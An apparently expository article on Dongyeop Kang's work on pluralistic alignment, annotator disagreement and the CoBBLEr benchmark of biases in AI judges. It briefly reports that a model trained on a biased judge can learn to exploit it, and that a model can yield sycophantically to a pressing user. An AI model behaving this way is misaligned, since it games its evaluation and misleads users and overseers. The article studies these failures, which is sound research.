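# Dongyeop Kang on human-centered NLP and pluralistic alignment

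## Kang's career, his research aims and the Pluralistic Alignment workshops

Dongyeop Kang is a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota. He works on natural language processing (NLP), which builds systems to analyze and produce human language, and leads the Minnesota NLP group. Much of the group's work is on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict and generate language. Kang wants these models to learn from how people think and write, to help experts without taking over their reasoning, and to reflect that people disagree. This last aim connects his work to pluralistic alignment, the attempt to design AI systems for people with different values and views, rather than for one average set of preferences. He helped organize workshops on the subject in 2024 and 2026.

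Kang completed his bachelor's and master's degrees at KAIST in South Korea in 2010. He received his PhD from Carnegie Mellon University in 2020 under Eduard Hovy, with a thesis on generating natural language, and interned at Microsoft Research, the Allen Institute for AI and Facebook AI Research during his doctorate. After a postdoctoral year with Marti Hearst at the University of California, Berkeley, he joined the University of Minnesota in 2021 and founded its NLP group, the department's first. In March 2026 he received a McKnight Land-Grant Professorship, a two-year, $50,000 award for new assistant professors. He recalled in the university's *Dongyeop Kang Earns McKnight Land-Grant Professorship* (2026) that his vision was "nowhere near the mainstream" of NLP when he arrived. He was then five years into a planned ten-year effort.

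### How people's judgments get into a model

A model learns what counts as offensive, polite or helpful partly from annotators, the people who label or rank texts so that developers can train or test it. In the simplest setup, several annotators label the same text and the developers keep only the majority label. If three of five annotators call a joke offensive, it goes into training with the label "offensive", just as it would if all five had agreed. The disagreement score, the share of annotators who did not choose the majority label, is 0.4 in this case, but datasets usually leave it out.

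Chatbots also learn from preference data. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. Developers commonly fit a Bradley–Terry model to these choices. It uses one scoring function for everybody, which gives each response a score *r*, and it sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. If 60 percent of people prefer A, its score is only about 0.4 higher than B's, but training still pushes the language model toward A, and it can end up giving A nearly every time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* describes this as disagreement collapsing into the majority signal. It proposes learning several scoring functions at once, so that the share of functions favoring A matches the share of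 people who do.

The pool of annotators also matters, and it is often small. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that Peking University hired 28 annotators to build one widely known safety dataset. Inviting the public to contribute does not necessarily make the pool more representative. More than 13,000 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant Conversations, a public effort in 35 languages, yet 89.1 percent of its annotators identified as male and their median age was 26.

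In 2023, Kang was already complaining to the University of Minnesota's *Meet the Faculty* that current models "treat disagreeing thoughts as outliers and filter them out". He wanted his group's systems to take on a distribution of opinions instead. His description is a little loose, since disagreement is mostly lost through averaging, which doesn't require filtering. But it fits the group's early work on annotators, such as "Everyone's Voice Matters", a study on predicting how much people will disagree about a text.

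### Thinking partners for experts

In his March 2026 research statement, *AI as Thinking Partners*, Kang argues that AI should extend human cognition and lighten its burdens. He calls this "human-centered amplification", according to the university's article. In practice it means recording how experts work, training models on those records, and building tools that help where a person is likely to get stuck. His broader goal, which he calls cognitive alignment, is to bring the way a model works closer to how people plan, read, write and reason.

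Unusually, Kang wants to record how people work, including their false starts. Ordinary training text is mostly finished documents, such as published papers and signed contracts, which leave the false starts out. His group has collected keystrokes from researchers drafting papers (ScholaWrite) and the working steps of lawyers (LawFlow), and it uses eye-tracking to study how readers compare texts.

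Kang told the University of Minnesota that it was never easy to persuade other AI researchers that human-centered work "goes beyond simple scaling." He does not reject scale, and in his statement he credits better writing partly to extra computation when a model answers. He also describes an experiment in which his group selected about 1,000 trajectories (records of the steps an AI agent took) from roughly 200,000, looking for branching, refinement and informative failures. Agents trained on this selection could outperform conventional large-scale methods, including generating many attempts and keeping the best. This is decent evidence that the content of the data matters more than its quantity. It is weaker evidence for Kang's larger program, because the group selected among synthetic trajectories and did not compare them with records of human work.

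In the statement, Kang writes that language models still struggle with long, iterative, self-reflective reasoning, but they have since improved quickly at it. His case for thinking partners also rests on how hard it is for people to judge a model's output. Practicing lawyers told his group that generative AI already improves the work of junior lawyers, but that adoption lags because judging the output is mentally demanding, especially for the inexperienced. A more capable model does not remove that problem and may make it worse, because its mistakes will be harder to spot.

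Kang names several risks that follow from this. Experts may trust AI too much or come to rely on it, take shortcuts in their reasoning, and grow more polarized. Junior lawyers may be sidelined unless tools teach them to check a model's output. He also worries about research itself, because models now both generate training data and grade the results, and errors can circulate between the two. As part of that line of work, his group's CoBBLEr study examines biases in AI judges (language models that rate or rank texts in place of people). For society at large, he fears uniform output and polarization.

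A concern with uniform output connects Kang's work on experts to his work on disagreement. He writes that AI often collapses perspectives shaped by different backgrounds, identities and cultures into a generalized "average". He goes further and argues that because cognition is itself pluralistic, pluralism is a core requirement of cognitively aligned AI, not something to add afterwards. He seems to mean that a model cannot match how people think by matching a composite person who does not exist.

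This works well for differences in method. Two good lawyers may plan the same case differently, and a tool that models only the average plan will serve neither. It works less well for differences in values, such as conflicting views about abortion. The existence of those views does not determine whether a chatbot should present them all, adopt the user's, or decline to take part. That choice also requires an argument about what the model is for.

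### Three kinds of pluralism

Much of the field takes its vocabulary from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic. The question of whether a city should expand car-free streets, an illustration from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), shows how much the three differ.

An **Overton-pluralistic** model lays out every reasonable answer. It would explain the case for expanding broadly, for expanding with exemptions, and for keeping current access. The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Formally, the window for a question *x* is the set W(x) of all reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the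 population would agree with it. Developers may also add top-down restrictions, for example for safety. If they draw the window badly, the model creates false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the model could state how much support each answer has, but say that models at the time were poor at this.

A **steerably pluralistic** model faithfully follows a perspective that someone specifies. If told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it would work out what that priority implies for the streets. Its response to a question *x* must be consistent with a specified attribute *a*, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought. A broad attribute, such as a nationality, can lead the model to caricature the people in that group.

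A **distributionally pluralistic** model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If half the residents want broad expansion, 30 percent want exemptions and 20 percent want no change, the model should answer in those proportions across many runs. In symbols, P_M(y | x) should match P_H(y | x), where M is the model and H the human population. Researchers need this property to simulate a survey, but it is odd in an adviser, because each user gets one answer drawn at random. Harmful opinions also appear as often as people hold them, unless developers first limit the range of answers.

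Ordinary training does not seem to make models pluralistic by itself. Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that standard alignment methods reduce distributional pluralism. Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) scored models for Overton pluralism in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, and the averages ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of a maximum of 1.0.

### Why a record of disagreement does not settle what to do

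Suppose a perfect survey shows that a city's residents split 50–30–20 over car-free streets. All three kinds of model could use that survey, but they would behave differently. Wu and Bodhwani therefore separate the study of disagreement in human labels, which NLP researchers call perspectivism, from pluralistic alignment, which concerns what a model should do about that disagreement. By that division, much of the Minnesota group's research on annotators is perspectivist. It provides evidence needed for pluralistic alignment but doesn't establish which of the three behaviors a model should have.

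Another question is whose preferences count as the target. Wu and Bodhwani construct a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, in which 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences correctly predicts that 50 percent choose A overall, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group. A good match with national opinion therefore proves little about how a model represents any particular community.

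A small average error can also hide the loss of a minority view. If 70, 20 and 10 percent of a group choose three answers and the model predicts 70, 30 and 0, it misplaces only a tenth of the total but leaves out the view of one person in ten.

Someone also has to set the weights in a system that combines several perspectives. Such a system might compute its output as P_M(y | x) = Σ α_k P_k(y | x), where P_k is the distribution of answers from perspective *k* and α_k is its weight. Population shares are the natural weights for estimating public opinion. With equal weights, splitting one of three perspectives into two raises its combined share from a third to a half, even if nobody has changed their mind. Protecting minorities requires a different rule. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) built a small jury of preference models that votes on candidate responses. The jury's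 make-up and the voting rule could both change the outcome substantially, and better annotation would not have determined which rule to use.

Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani surveyed, 29 stated both a pluralistic goal and a real human population to test it against. Some pursued several combinations of goal and population, for a total of 38: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and only 4 Overton. None of the four Overton cases divided its population by country or subgroup, so none tested whether a model that covers the range of views in one country or community does as well for another.

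### The workshops of 2024 and 2026

The first Pluralistic Alignment Workshop was held at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, in Vancouver on 14 December 2024. Kang writes that he "founded" it. The program from NeurIPS (2024) lists nine organizers without singling anyone out: Mikhail Terekhov, Moksh Jain, Ruyuan Wan, Maarten Sap, Mitchell Gordon, Kang, Caglar Gulcehre, Amy Zhang and He He. Kang may have had the idea and shared the work of organizing, but the public record establishes only that he was one of the nine.

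The organizers believed that existing alignment methods cannot capture the range of conflicting values in the real world. They asked for new ways to collect data, design algorithms and structure human-AI interaction, and they looked to governance and consensus-building for models for handling conflict. The speakers came from several fields. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave an afternoon keynote, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote Talk* listing, and NeurIPS lists another by Michael Bernstein, who studies human-computer interaction. The philosopher Seth Lazar spoke on the philosophical foundations of pluralistic alignment, according to Stone (2025) in *NeurIPS Keynote*.

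The papers tended to propose technical methods. *PAL*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, replaces the single scoring function of ordinary preference training with a map on which every response is a point and every person has an ideal point. A person prefers whichever response lies closer to their ideal point. Each ideal point is a mixture of a few shared prototypes, so the method does not have to learn every new user from scratch. Sriyash Poddar and four co-authors, whom NeurIPS's *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* page also lists as presenters, work on reward models that adapt to the individual. Ziems and colleagues count such models as a route to steerable pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) groups work by Peter Vamplew and colleagues with methods that steer a model's output while it is running, rather than training different preferences into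 it.

The second workshop took place on 11 July 2026 in Seoul, at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. It again had nine organizers. Kang, Wan, Sap and Zhang returned. The new organizers included Taylor Sorensen and Liwei Jiang, who both co-wrote the 2024 roadmap, and two professors at Korean universities, JinYeong Bak and Yohan Jo. Gordon left the committee and became a speaker, alongside Alice Oh of KAIST, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon and Xiaoyuan Yi of Microsoft Research Asia, according to the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop's *Pluralistic Alignment @ ICML 2026 Workshop* (2026).

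The workshop's stated aims changed little. The abstract of ICML's *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* repeats much of the 2024 text but adds "preference elicitation" and optimization for several stakeholders at once. It also lists the invited experts' fields (AI safety, political philosophy, social science and human-computer interaction), while the 2024 version referred only to "various fields". The mention of safety is notable because Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, had observed two months before the first workshop that papers on value pluralism showed little concern with safety questions.

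The field around the workshop changed more than the workshop's program did. In 2024 the roadmap mostly set out definitions and possible tests. By the Seoul meeting, there was a benchmark for Overton pluralism, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* had described a single small model trained to offer several perspectives. An earlier system needed a set of community-specific models and another model to merge their answers. The main ICML program included an oral presentation on VALUEFLOW, a method for steering models toward chosen values with adjustable strength, according to AIDAS Lab's *VALUEFLOW has been selected for an oral presentation at ICML 2026!* (2026).

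### Who decides which views count

All three definitions require someone to decide which answers are reasonable, which attributes a user may steer toward, or which population the model should match. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that developers may want to disallow hate speech and that the choice of permitted attributes can be subjective or arbitrary.

Under the Overton definition, a view that 2 percent of people hold on a question with no decisive evidence may fail the test of "significant swaths", however much it deserves a hearing. A hateful view that 30 percent hold passes, unless someone adds a top-down restriction. Raising the threshold would exclude more minority views, while lowering it would admit more hateful ones. Ziems and colleagues argue that pluralistic methods still define what is "in bounds", and so may silence marginalized people whose views fall outside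 the mainstream. The organizers of the Seoul workshop treated the opposite case as unsolved, and their call for papers lists as a research topic what to do when pluralistic AI represents values "that are offensive to some cultural groups".

The power of model owners strengthens the objection. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann won an award at the same ICML for a position paper arguing that alignment methods can serve censorship and manipulation as easily as they prevent harm. LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026) lists their examples, including Chinese companies filtering political content and Elon Musk's public efforts to steer the chatbot Grok. A model that its owner can steer toward any perspective is more useful for censorship and manipulation than one that nobody can steer.

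Steering may also undermine Kang's hope that pluralistic AI will reduce polarization. Ziems and colleagues warn that models that adopt each user's values may create personal echo chambers. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can represent a population well on average and still give in to whichever user is pressing it in conversation, so that this user never encounters the other views. The paper's tests on two leading models, using prompts designed to apply pressure, showed that the problem can be measured.

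Some defenders accept limits. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on sociology to explain where differing views come from, argues that not every preference should be "surfaced, weighted, or enacted". That is sensible, but it leaves open who sets the limits. A better reply is that someone also decides which views count when a system is trained on averaged preferences. Its developers chose the annotators, the question and the scoring rule, and the losing views disappeared without anyone having to defend the decision. Pluralistic methods at least let outsiders challenge such choices, if developers publish them. Wu and Bodhwani ask for this disclosure when they insist that any claim to pluralism name both the behavior and the people who define success. Freedman's jury goes further, since its members and voting rule are explicit and its weights can change as values shift, but so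 far it has run only on simulated annotators.

This answers the charge that pluralism is more arbitrary than what it replaces, but it leaves open who should make the decisions. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) suggests that better algorithms will not be enough, because commercial deployment rewards a single consistent voice and disagreement tends to survive only where institutions commit to preserving it. Kang proposes to resolve conflicts between societal values with crowdsourced scenarios, but the paper he cites for this is about balancing several writing styles in one text. A writer can usually include some of each style, whereas a city council has to decide yes or no on whether its chatbot may voice a view that some residents find hateful.

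## Predicting and modeling disagreement among annotators

Most datasets have only three to five votes per text, so a split vote is hard to interpret. The text may be divisive, or the annotators may be an unusual group. Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, tried to separate the two explanations. They trained a language model to predict how much annotators would disagree about a text, then tested whether details such as the annotators' age, gender and race improved its predictions.

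### The disagreement score

The disagreement score for a text *x* is 1 − max_k r_k(x), where r_k(x) is the share of annotators who gave *x* the label *k*. For example, five annotators in the study judged how widely people hold the view "It's okay to have abortion". Three chose "controversial", one chose "common belief", and one answered that people occasionally think this, so the score is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. Wan and colleagues also used a cruder binary version, which is 1 if any annotator disagrees and 0 otherwise.

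The study covers five datasets. In SBIC, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, three annotators judged whether a social media post could offend anyone. The other four have five annotators per text:

- Social Chemistry 101 asks how many people would agree with a rule of thumb about behavior, as in the abortion example.
- Scruples-dilemmas asks which of two actions is less ethical.
- DynaSent asks whether a review is positive, negative or neutral.
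- Wikipedia Politeness asks for a rating of an editor's request on a 25-point scale.

A single score can miss disagreement. Five annotators rated one Wikipedia request 5, 13, 9, 11 and 11, but the study reduces ratings to "polite" or "impolite", so all five count as "impolite" and the score is 0. Social Chemistry has a different problem, because its annotators estimate public opinion rather than give their own. If all five had called the abortion statement "controversial", its score would have been 0, even though they would have been agreeing that the public is divided.

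The SBIC data released on Hugging Face's *SBIC Disagreement* page has scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, but under the formula three votes should give 0, 1/3 or 2/3. The group probably rescaled the scores so that a three-way split counts as 1.

### Predicting disagreement from text and demographics

The predictor is RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. Wan and colleagues trained it to minimize mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between the predicted score and the real one. They also rounded its predictions to the nearest possible score and computed F1, a measure of correct classification that runs here from 0 to 100.

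F1 for predicting disagreement from text alone ranged from 11.8 on DynaSent to 66.0 on SBIC. With the binary score, F1 rose to 74.9 on DynaSent but fell to 0 on Social Chemistry and Scruples-dilemmas, because the model gave the same answer for every text. Predictability therefore depends heavily on the dataset and on how disagreement is defined.

Only SBIC and Social Chemistry record who the annotators were. Wan and colleagues added this information in two ways. In the group version, they made one training example per text, with the profiles of all its annotators in front. In the individual version, they made a separate example for each annotator, with only that annotator's profile in front of the text. Each of these separate examples had the same target, the disagreement score of the whole panel.

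| Input | SBIC: F1 | SBIC: MSE | Social Chemistry: F1 | Social Chemistry: MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 66.0 | 0.086 | 52.3 | 0.056 |
| Text and all annotators' profiles | 64.6–65.4 | 0.086–0.087 | 14.6–16.9 | 0.065–0.073 |
| Text and one annotator's profile | 85.6 | 0.033 | 48.8–50.7 | 0.009 |

The ranges come from two ways of phrasing the profiles. Individual profiles helped a great deal on SBIC. On Social Chemistry they cut the typical error from about 0.24 to 0.09 (the square roots of the MSEs), but F1 did not improve. This can happen because predictions that move closer to the right level lower the MSE, but they raise F1 only if they reach that level.

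Demographics explain this pattern poorly. A list of all the profiles contains all the information in a single profile, yet the list didn't help on SBIC and greatly lowered the F1 on Social Chemistry. Wan and colleagues suggest that separate examples resemble how annotators work, independently of one another. They also concede that this amounts to oversampling, since the model trains on three or five copies of each text.

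A test in their appendix favors the second explanation. On Social Chemistry, adding only gender or only age lowered the MSE to 0.008, and adding only education, only race, or all four attributes lowered it to 0.009. If the content of the profiles were causing the improvement, it should matter which attribute the model gets.

A more serious problem may be that copies of one text with the same target ended up in both the training set and the test set, which would have let the model do well by memorizing texts. This could have happened if Wan and colleagues split the individual examples at random, but they do not describe how they split the data. SBIC's creators kept each post within a single split, so reusing their splits would have avoided the problem for that dataset. The study also doesn't include a control that repeats each text with randomly shuffled profiles to see whether the error falls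 just as far. Until someone runs that control, the jump from 66.0 to 85.6 is weak evidence that demographics predict disagreement.

### Simulating 140 annotators

Wan and colleagues then used the trained predictor to simulate other annotators. They combined four genders, seven ethnicities and five age ranges into 140 artificial profiles, paired each profile with 600 randomly chosen texts from each dataset, and recorded the predicted scores. They attribute disagreement to the text if the prediction hardly changes across profiles, and to the choice of annotators if it varies widely or is far from the real annotators' score.

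Wan and colleagues give the example "It is understandable to want to spend holidays with family." Its recorded disagreement score was 0.5, but the simulated profiles lowered the prediction to 0.04. They take such outliers as a sign that the score would change with different annotators. They may be right, but the model might also predict agreement for any bland sentence, and only labels from new annotators could show which explanation is correct.

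Stable predictions in the simulation are also hard to interpret. They could mean that people of every background would split over the text in the same way, or that the model has learned to ignore the profiles. The appendix results make the second possibility quite likely. For many of the 140 profiles, the model was also extrapolating from almost no annotators. SBIC's annotators were 82 percent white and 63 percent liberal, with Asian, Hispanic and Black annotators at 4 percent each. In Social Chemistry, 89 percent were white, and nearly all were women or men.

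Wan and colleagues hope that developers will use predicted disagreement scores to decide how many annotators each text needs, perhaps one or two where the model predicts agreement and five or more where it doesn't. This would save money, but if the model wrongly predicted agreement, the error would be hard to notice because a single annotator's label can't reveal disagreement. They also warn that collecting annotators' demographic details threatens privacy and that systems trained on those details may develop new biases against particular groups.

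### What a profile reveals about a person

Other researchers have run the missing control on a related task, predicting each annotator's own label. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used 111,780 judgments of whether online comments were toxic, from 5,002 annotators. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Their basic model had a separate output layer for each annotator. They then added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and compared these with layers for randomly shuffled groups.

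Real groups did no better than shuffled ones. For women, F1 was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with shuffled groups. No difference was statistically significant for any attribute. Orlikowski and colleagues add that this does not show that demographics are useless. Their model already had each person's labels for about 20 other comments, and they tested one attribute at a time.

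Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) addressed both limits in a follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a larger and newer language model, on five datasets with 2,614 annotators, and gave it each person's age, gender, race and education together. When the model had seen an annotator's other labels in training, the profile improved its predictions, though a plain ID number improved them more. For annotators it had never seen, the profile barely improved on predictions from the text alone. The gains came mostly from annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data, so the model had been using the profile to identify individuals.

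The 140 simulated annotators fall under the unseen case, where profiles helped least. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge contrary evidence from Fleisig and colleagues, who found in 2023 that demographics improved individual predictions while IDs made them worse. Groups also differ in how they annotate. Older annotators tend to rate texts as more polite, for example, and race has a clearer effect when the texts concern race. But annotator characteristics explain less than 10 percent of the variation in several common datasets. Group differences are therefore a good reason to recruit varied annotators, but a poor basis for guessing how a person of a given age and race would have answered.

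### Opinions that nobody gave

How a person labeled other texts is a better guide, and the Minnesota group tried to use it. In *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions*, Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues (2023) treat a dataset as a spreadsheet with a row for each text and a column for each annotator. Most of the cells are empty. SBIC, as they use it, has 304 annotators and three labels per text, so about 1 percent of the cells are full. They fill in the rest with methods like those used to recommend films, which assume that people who agreed before will agree again.

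In all six datasets, the labels had lower variance after the group filled in the missing ones with neural collaborative filtering, usually the most accurate of the three methods they tried. Training on the completed data generally made predictions worse or left them unchanged. In a hate speech dataset, F1 for individual annotators' labels (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.717 to 0.654 on the texts with the most disagreement and barely changed on those with the least. With politeness ratings, though, F1 fell most on the texts where annotators agreed most, from 0.481 to 0.352. Imputation didn't help with the most divisive texts in any of the three datasets that the group broke down by level of disagreement.

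Imputation helped in one setting, where Lowmanstone and colleagues asked ChatGPT to predict a label from each of the 30 annotators who had labeled the least, and showed it either their real labels or imputed ones. Imputed labels did better on five of six datasets, and on a sentiment dataset they raised F1 from 0.31 to 0.60. But the researchers tested one prediction per annotator and reported results for the best-performing prompt, so the smaller gains are weak evidence that imputation helps.

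Kang lists imputation among his methods for detecting, describing and augmenting underrepresented viewpoints. The study by Lowmanstone and colleagues mostly suggests that imputation does not help with this, at least with the fairly basic methods tested. They also warn that synthetic opinions may discourage developers from asking real people.

A language model can also produce opinions without imitating any particular annotator. Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, asked models to agree and disagree with a statement in as many ways as possible. For each opinion, the model gave a stance, a few words naming the values behind it (the "criteria"), and its reasons. The researchers kept asking for more opinions, up to 20, and counted the distinct clusters of criteria. GPT-4 typically produced 8 clusters for agreeing with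 a social norm and 7 for disagreeing, but only 4 or 5 for each side of a hate speech judgment.

The researchers compared GPT-4 with crowd workers and describe their performance as on par. The workers' opinions yielded slightly more clusters than GPT-4's for social norms (9.2 against 8.1 on the agreeing side) and clearly more for debate topics (11.0 against 8.3 on the disagreeing side). One person usually produced fewer than GPT-4, but two people together tended to match or exceed it.

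Counting clusters may overstate how diverse GPT-4's opinions are. In a published example about hard work, GPT-4 objects that it causes burnout, takes time from family and health, and disturbs peace of mind. These three objections have nine criteria words between them but express roughly one idea, that overwork makes people unhappy. The human objections also mention burnout, but they add a different kind of argument, that working smart can be more effective than working hard. GPT-4 also extracted and clustered the criteria for the human opinions, so the measurement was not independent of the model being tested.

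The study is closer to Overton pluralism, which covers the range of reasonable answers, than to matching how many people hold each one. Kang cites it in his research statement in connection with aligning models to survey distributions, but Hayati and colleagues did not compare the study's opinions with survey data and leave that to future work. The crowd workers were mostly white, with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, so matching the range of their opinions is a modest target.

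### Learning from close votes

Disagreement can also help train an ordinary classifier. Suppose nine of ten annotators call one review positive and six of ten call another positive. Both reviews get the same majority label, although the votes suggest the first is more clearly positive. *Prefer to Classify* (Kim, Shin and Kang, 2023) uses this difference as a training signal. Its model learns both the usual labels and which of two texts fits a label better, using the Bradley–Terry formula that developers apply to chatbot responses.

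Another term in the training loss links the two tasks. If text A fits label *y* better than text B does, this term adds a penalty of max(0, p_y(B) − p_y(A)), where p_y is the probability the model gives to that label. The penalty is zero when the model gives the label a higher probability for A. For comparisons based on vote records, the method also requires a larger gap in probability where the gap in votes was larger.

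The comparisons came from existing vote records, crowd workers and GPT-3. On six datasets with vote records, the method cut errors by an average of 7.59 percent relative to standard training, and by 4.27 percent relative to the best earlier method for learning from disagreement. The absolute gains were small; for example, accuracy on one dataset of offensive texts rose from 75.88 to 77.81 percent. On four other datasets, comparisons from GPT-3 cut errors by 11.55 percent.

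Kim and colleagues started with 7,500 labeled texts from DynaSent and tested adding 5,000 annotations, either as ordinary labels or as comparisons between pairs of texts. The extra labels raised accuracy on easy texts from 80.00 to 84.21 percent but lowered it from 59.33 to 57.86 percent on texts that divided annotators. Comparisons by crowd workers raised accuracy on the high-disagreement texts to 62.08 percent and brought the model's probabilities a little closer to the actual split of votes. These comparisons were expensive, at $1.60 for ten pairs, but GPT-3 supplied 5,000 for $8 that worked nearly as well.

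This is good evidence that discarded votes contain useful information. It is weaker support for pluralism, because accuracy here still means agreement with the majority label, and a classifier can predict the majority's view of a divisive text more reliably without representing the minority any better. Kang presents the method as a way to model individual preferences, but it learns how texts compare and does not model individual people.

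*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, the paper on writing styles that Kang cites for conflicts between societal values, also trains a model on several signals at once. It uses reinforcement learning with a reward for each style and adjusts the weights between rewards during training. The same method could in principle combine rewards that represent different values.

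### How annotators read before they choose

The group's newest study on this topic, *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), records how annotators read before they make a judgment. In the study, 300 people compared pairs of chatbot responses, with three people judging each of 1,000 pairs. The study used mouse tracking, which is cheaper than eye tracking and works online, although Kang's research statement describes the data as eye-tracking. Participants moved the mouse over blurred text to reveal the words, so the software could record what they read and for how long. Earlier research found that such traces resemble eye movements fairly closely.

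Participants reread some text in 54 percent of trials. They reread the response they eventually chose in 38.4 percent of cases and the one they rejected in 25.4 percent. Among people who reread anything, 74 percent returned to their chosen response last, perhaps as a final check. Participants also tended to skip the later parts of responses, which matters for chatbot training because developers generally assume a preference reflects the whole response.

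Rereading was associated with higher agreement between annotators, while long reading times and frequent movement between sections were associated with lower agreement. These are correlations, and the second may only reflect that close calls take longer. Still, the reading data from de Langis and colleagues adds information that the disagreement score lacks, since the score gives the same weight to a dissenter who read both responses carefully and to one who stopped halfway. A developer could use reading traces to begin to distinguish a considered minority view from a careless vote, without asking for anyone's age, race or politics.

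## Biases in AI judges and differences between AI and human text

Paying several people to compare every pair of chatbot responses is slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model instead. These AI judges rank chatbots on leaderboards and supply the scores for reinforcement learning. If a judge has a consistent bias, a model trained on its scores can learn to exploit it.

### How CoBBLEr tests a judge

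In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) used their CoBBLEr benchmark to test 16 models as judges, including GPT-4, ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Each model first answered 50 questions, half from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and half requiring several steps of reasoning. The models then compared the answers in pairs, including their own, and picked the more coherent answer in each pair with the help of a reference answer. Fifteen models give 105 pairs per question, or 5,250 in total, and each judge saw every pair in both orders.

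The benchmark covers six biases:

- **Order bias:** choosing an answer because of its position.
- **Compassion fade:** judging differently when the prompt gives the models' real names instead of aliases such as "System Star". The psychological term it borrows means something rather different.
- **Egocentric bias:** preferring one's own answers regardless of quality.
- **Salience bias:** preferring answers for their length.
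- **Bandwagon effect:** following a supposed majority.
- **Attentional bias:** being swayed by irrelevant details, such as "System Star likes to eat oranges and apples."

Order bias is an example of how the scoring works. Suppose a judge sees answer A before answer B and picks A, then sees B first and picks B. It has chosen the first position both times, so we can't learn from its verdicts which answer is better. A judge that chose at random would pick the first position twice in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of pairs, the second position twice in another 0.25, and the same answer twice in the remaining half.

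When shown each pair of answers in both orders, GPT-4 chose the first position both times in 17 percent of pairs and the second in 6 percent, so its verdicts conflicted in 23 percent. ChatGPT's verdicts conflicted in 41 percent, nearly always in favor of the first answer. Baize, a small open model, chose the second position both times in 95 percent of pairs. Developers can catch this bias by running both orders and throwing out conflicting verdicts, but this would remove at least 95 percent of Baize's.

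For the bandwagon test, the researchers added a made-up statistic to the prompt, such as "85% believe that System Star is better." ChatGPT chose the system favored by the fake majority in 86 percent of cases, and GPT-4 in none. When the researchers changed the figure to 0 percent, ChatGPT's score fell to zero, so it was evidently responding to the number. Vicuna's score barely moved (0.81 to 0.79), so it seems to have responded to the claim that people prefer a system, regardless of the percentage.

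### Are AI judges more biased than people?

Koo and colleagues conclude that most language models show these biases more strongly than people do. To compare them directly, they had crowd workers judge 750 pairs for each of four biases, and set the results beside those of a single model, Vicuna. Adding GPT-4 and ChatGPT from the main experiment changes the picture:

| Bias | Random choice | People | Vicuna | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
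|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Longer answer preferred | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Bandwagon | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Distraction | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The order row gives the score for whichever position the judge favored. GPT-4 scored lower than people on order, bandwagon and distraction, and only slightly higher on length. The general conclusion therefore holds for many 2023 models but not for GPT-4, the strongest one.

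GPT-4's scores of zero are odd, though, because Koo and colleagues expected an unbiased judge to choose the highlighted answer about a quarter of the time, since it will sometimes be the better one. A judge that never chooses it may be avoiding whatever the prompt draws attention to. GPT-4 also scored zero when the prompt claimed that 0 percent of people preferred the answer, but that result doesn't show whether it was avoiding highlighted answers. GPT-4 clearly did not follow the fake majority, but its score does not establish that it judged those answers on their merits.

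When the prompt included real model names, GPT-4's verdict depended on the order of the two answers in 79 percent of pairs, compared with 23 percent when the labels were anonymous. Random choice would produce about 50 percent. Testing only with anonymous labels would not have revealed how strongly order could affect GPT-4's verdicts.

### What an overlap of 0.44 means

The study also compared whole rankings. Six crowd workers ranked answers from 13 models, and the researchers ranked the same models by how many pairwise contests they won with each AI judge. They measured similarity with rank-biased overlap (RBO), which runs from 0 to 1:

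RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d

Here A_d is the share of the top *d* systems that two rankings have in common, and *p* controls how quickly the weight falls down the list. In this study the top five places carried 86 percent of the weight. The average overlap was 0.44 between people and models, and 0.54 among people.

Koo and colleagues write the first figure as "44%" agreement, but this does not mean that people and models reached the same verdict 44 percent of the time. A judge could agree with a person on most pairs and still score poorly because the two disagree about the best few systems.

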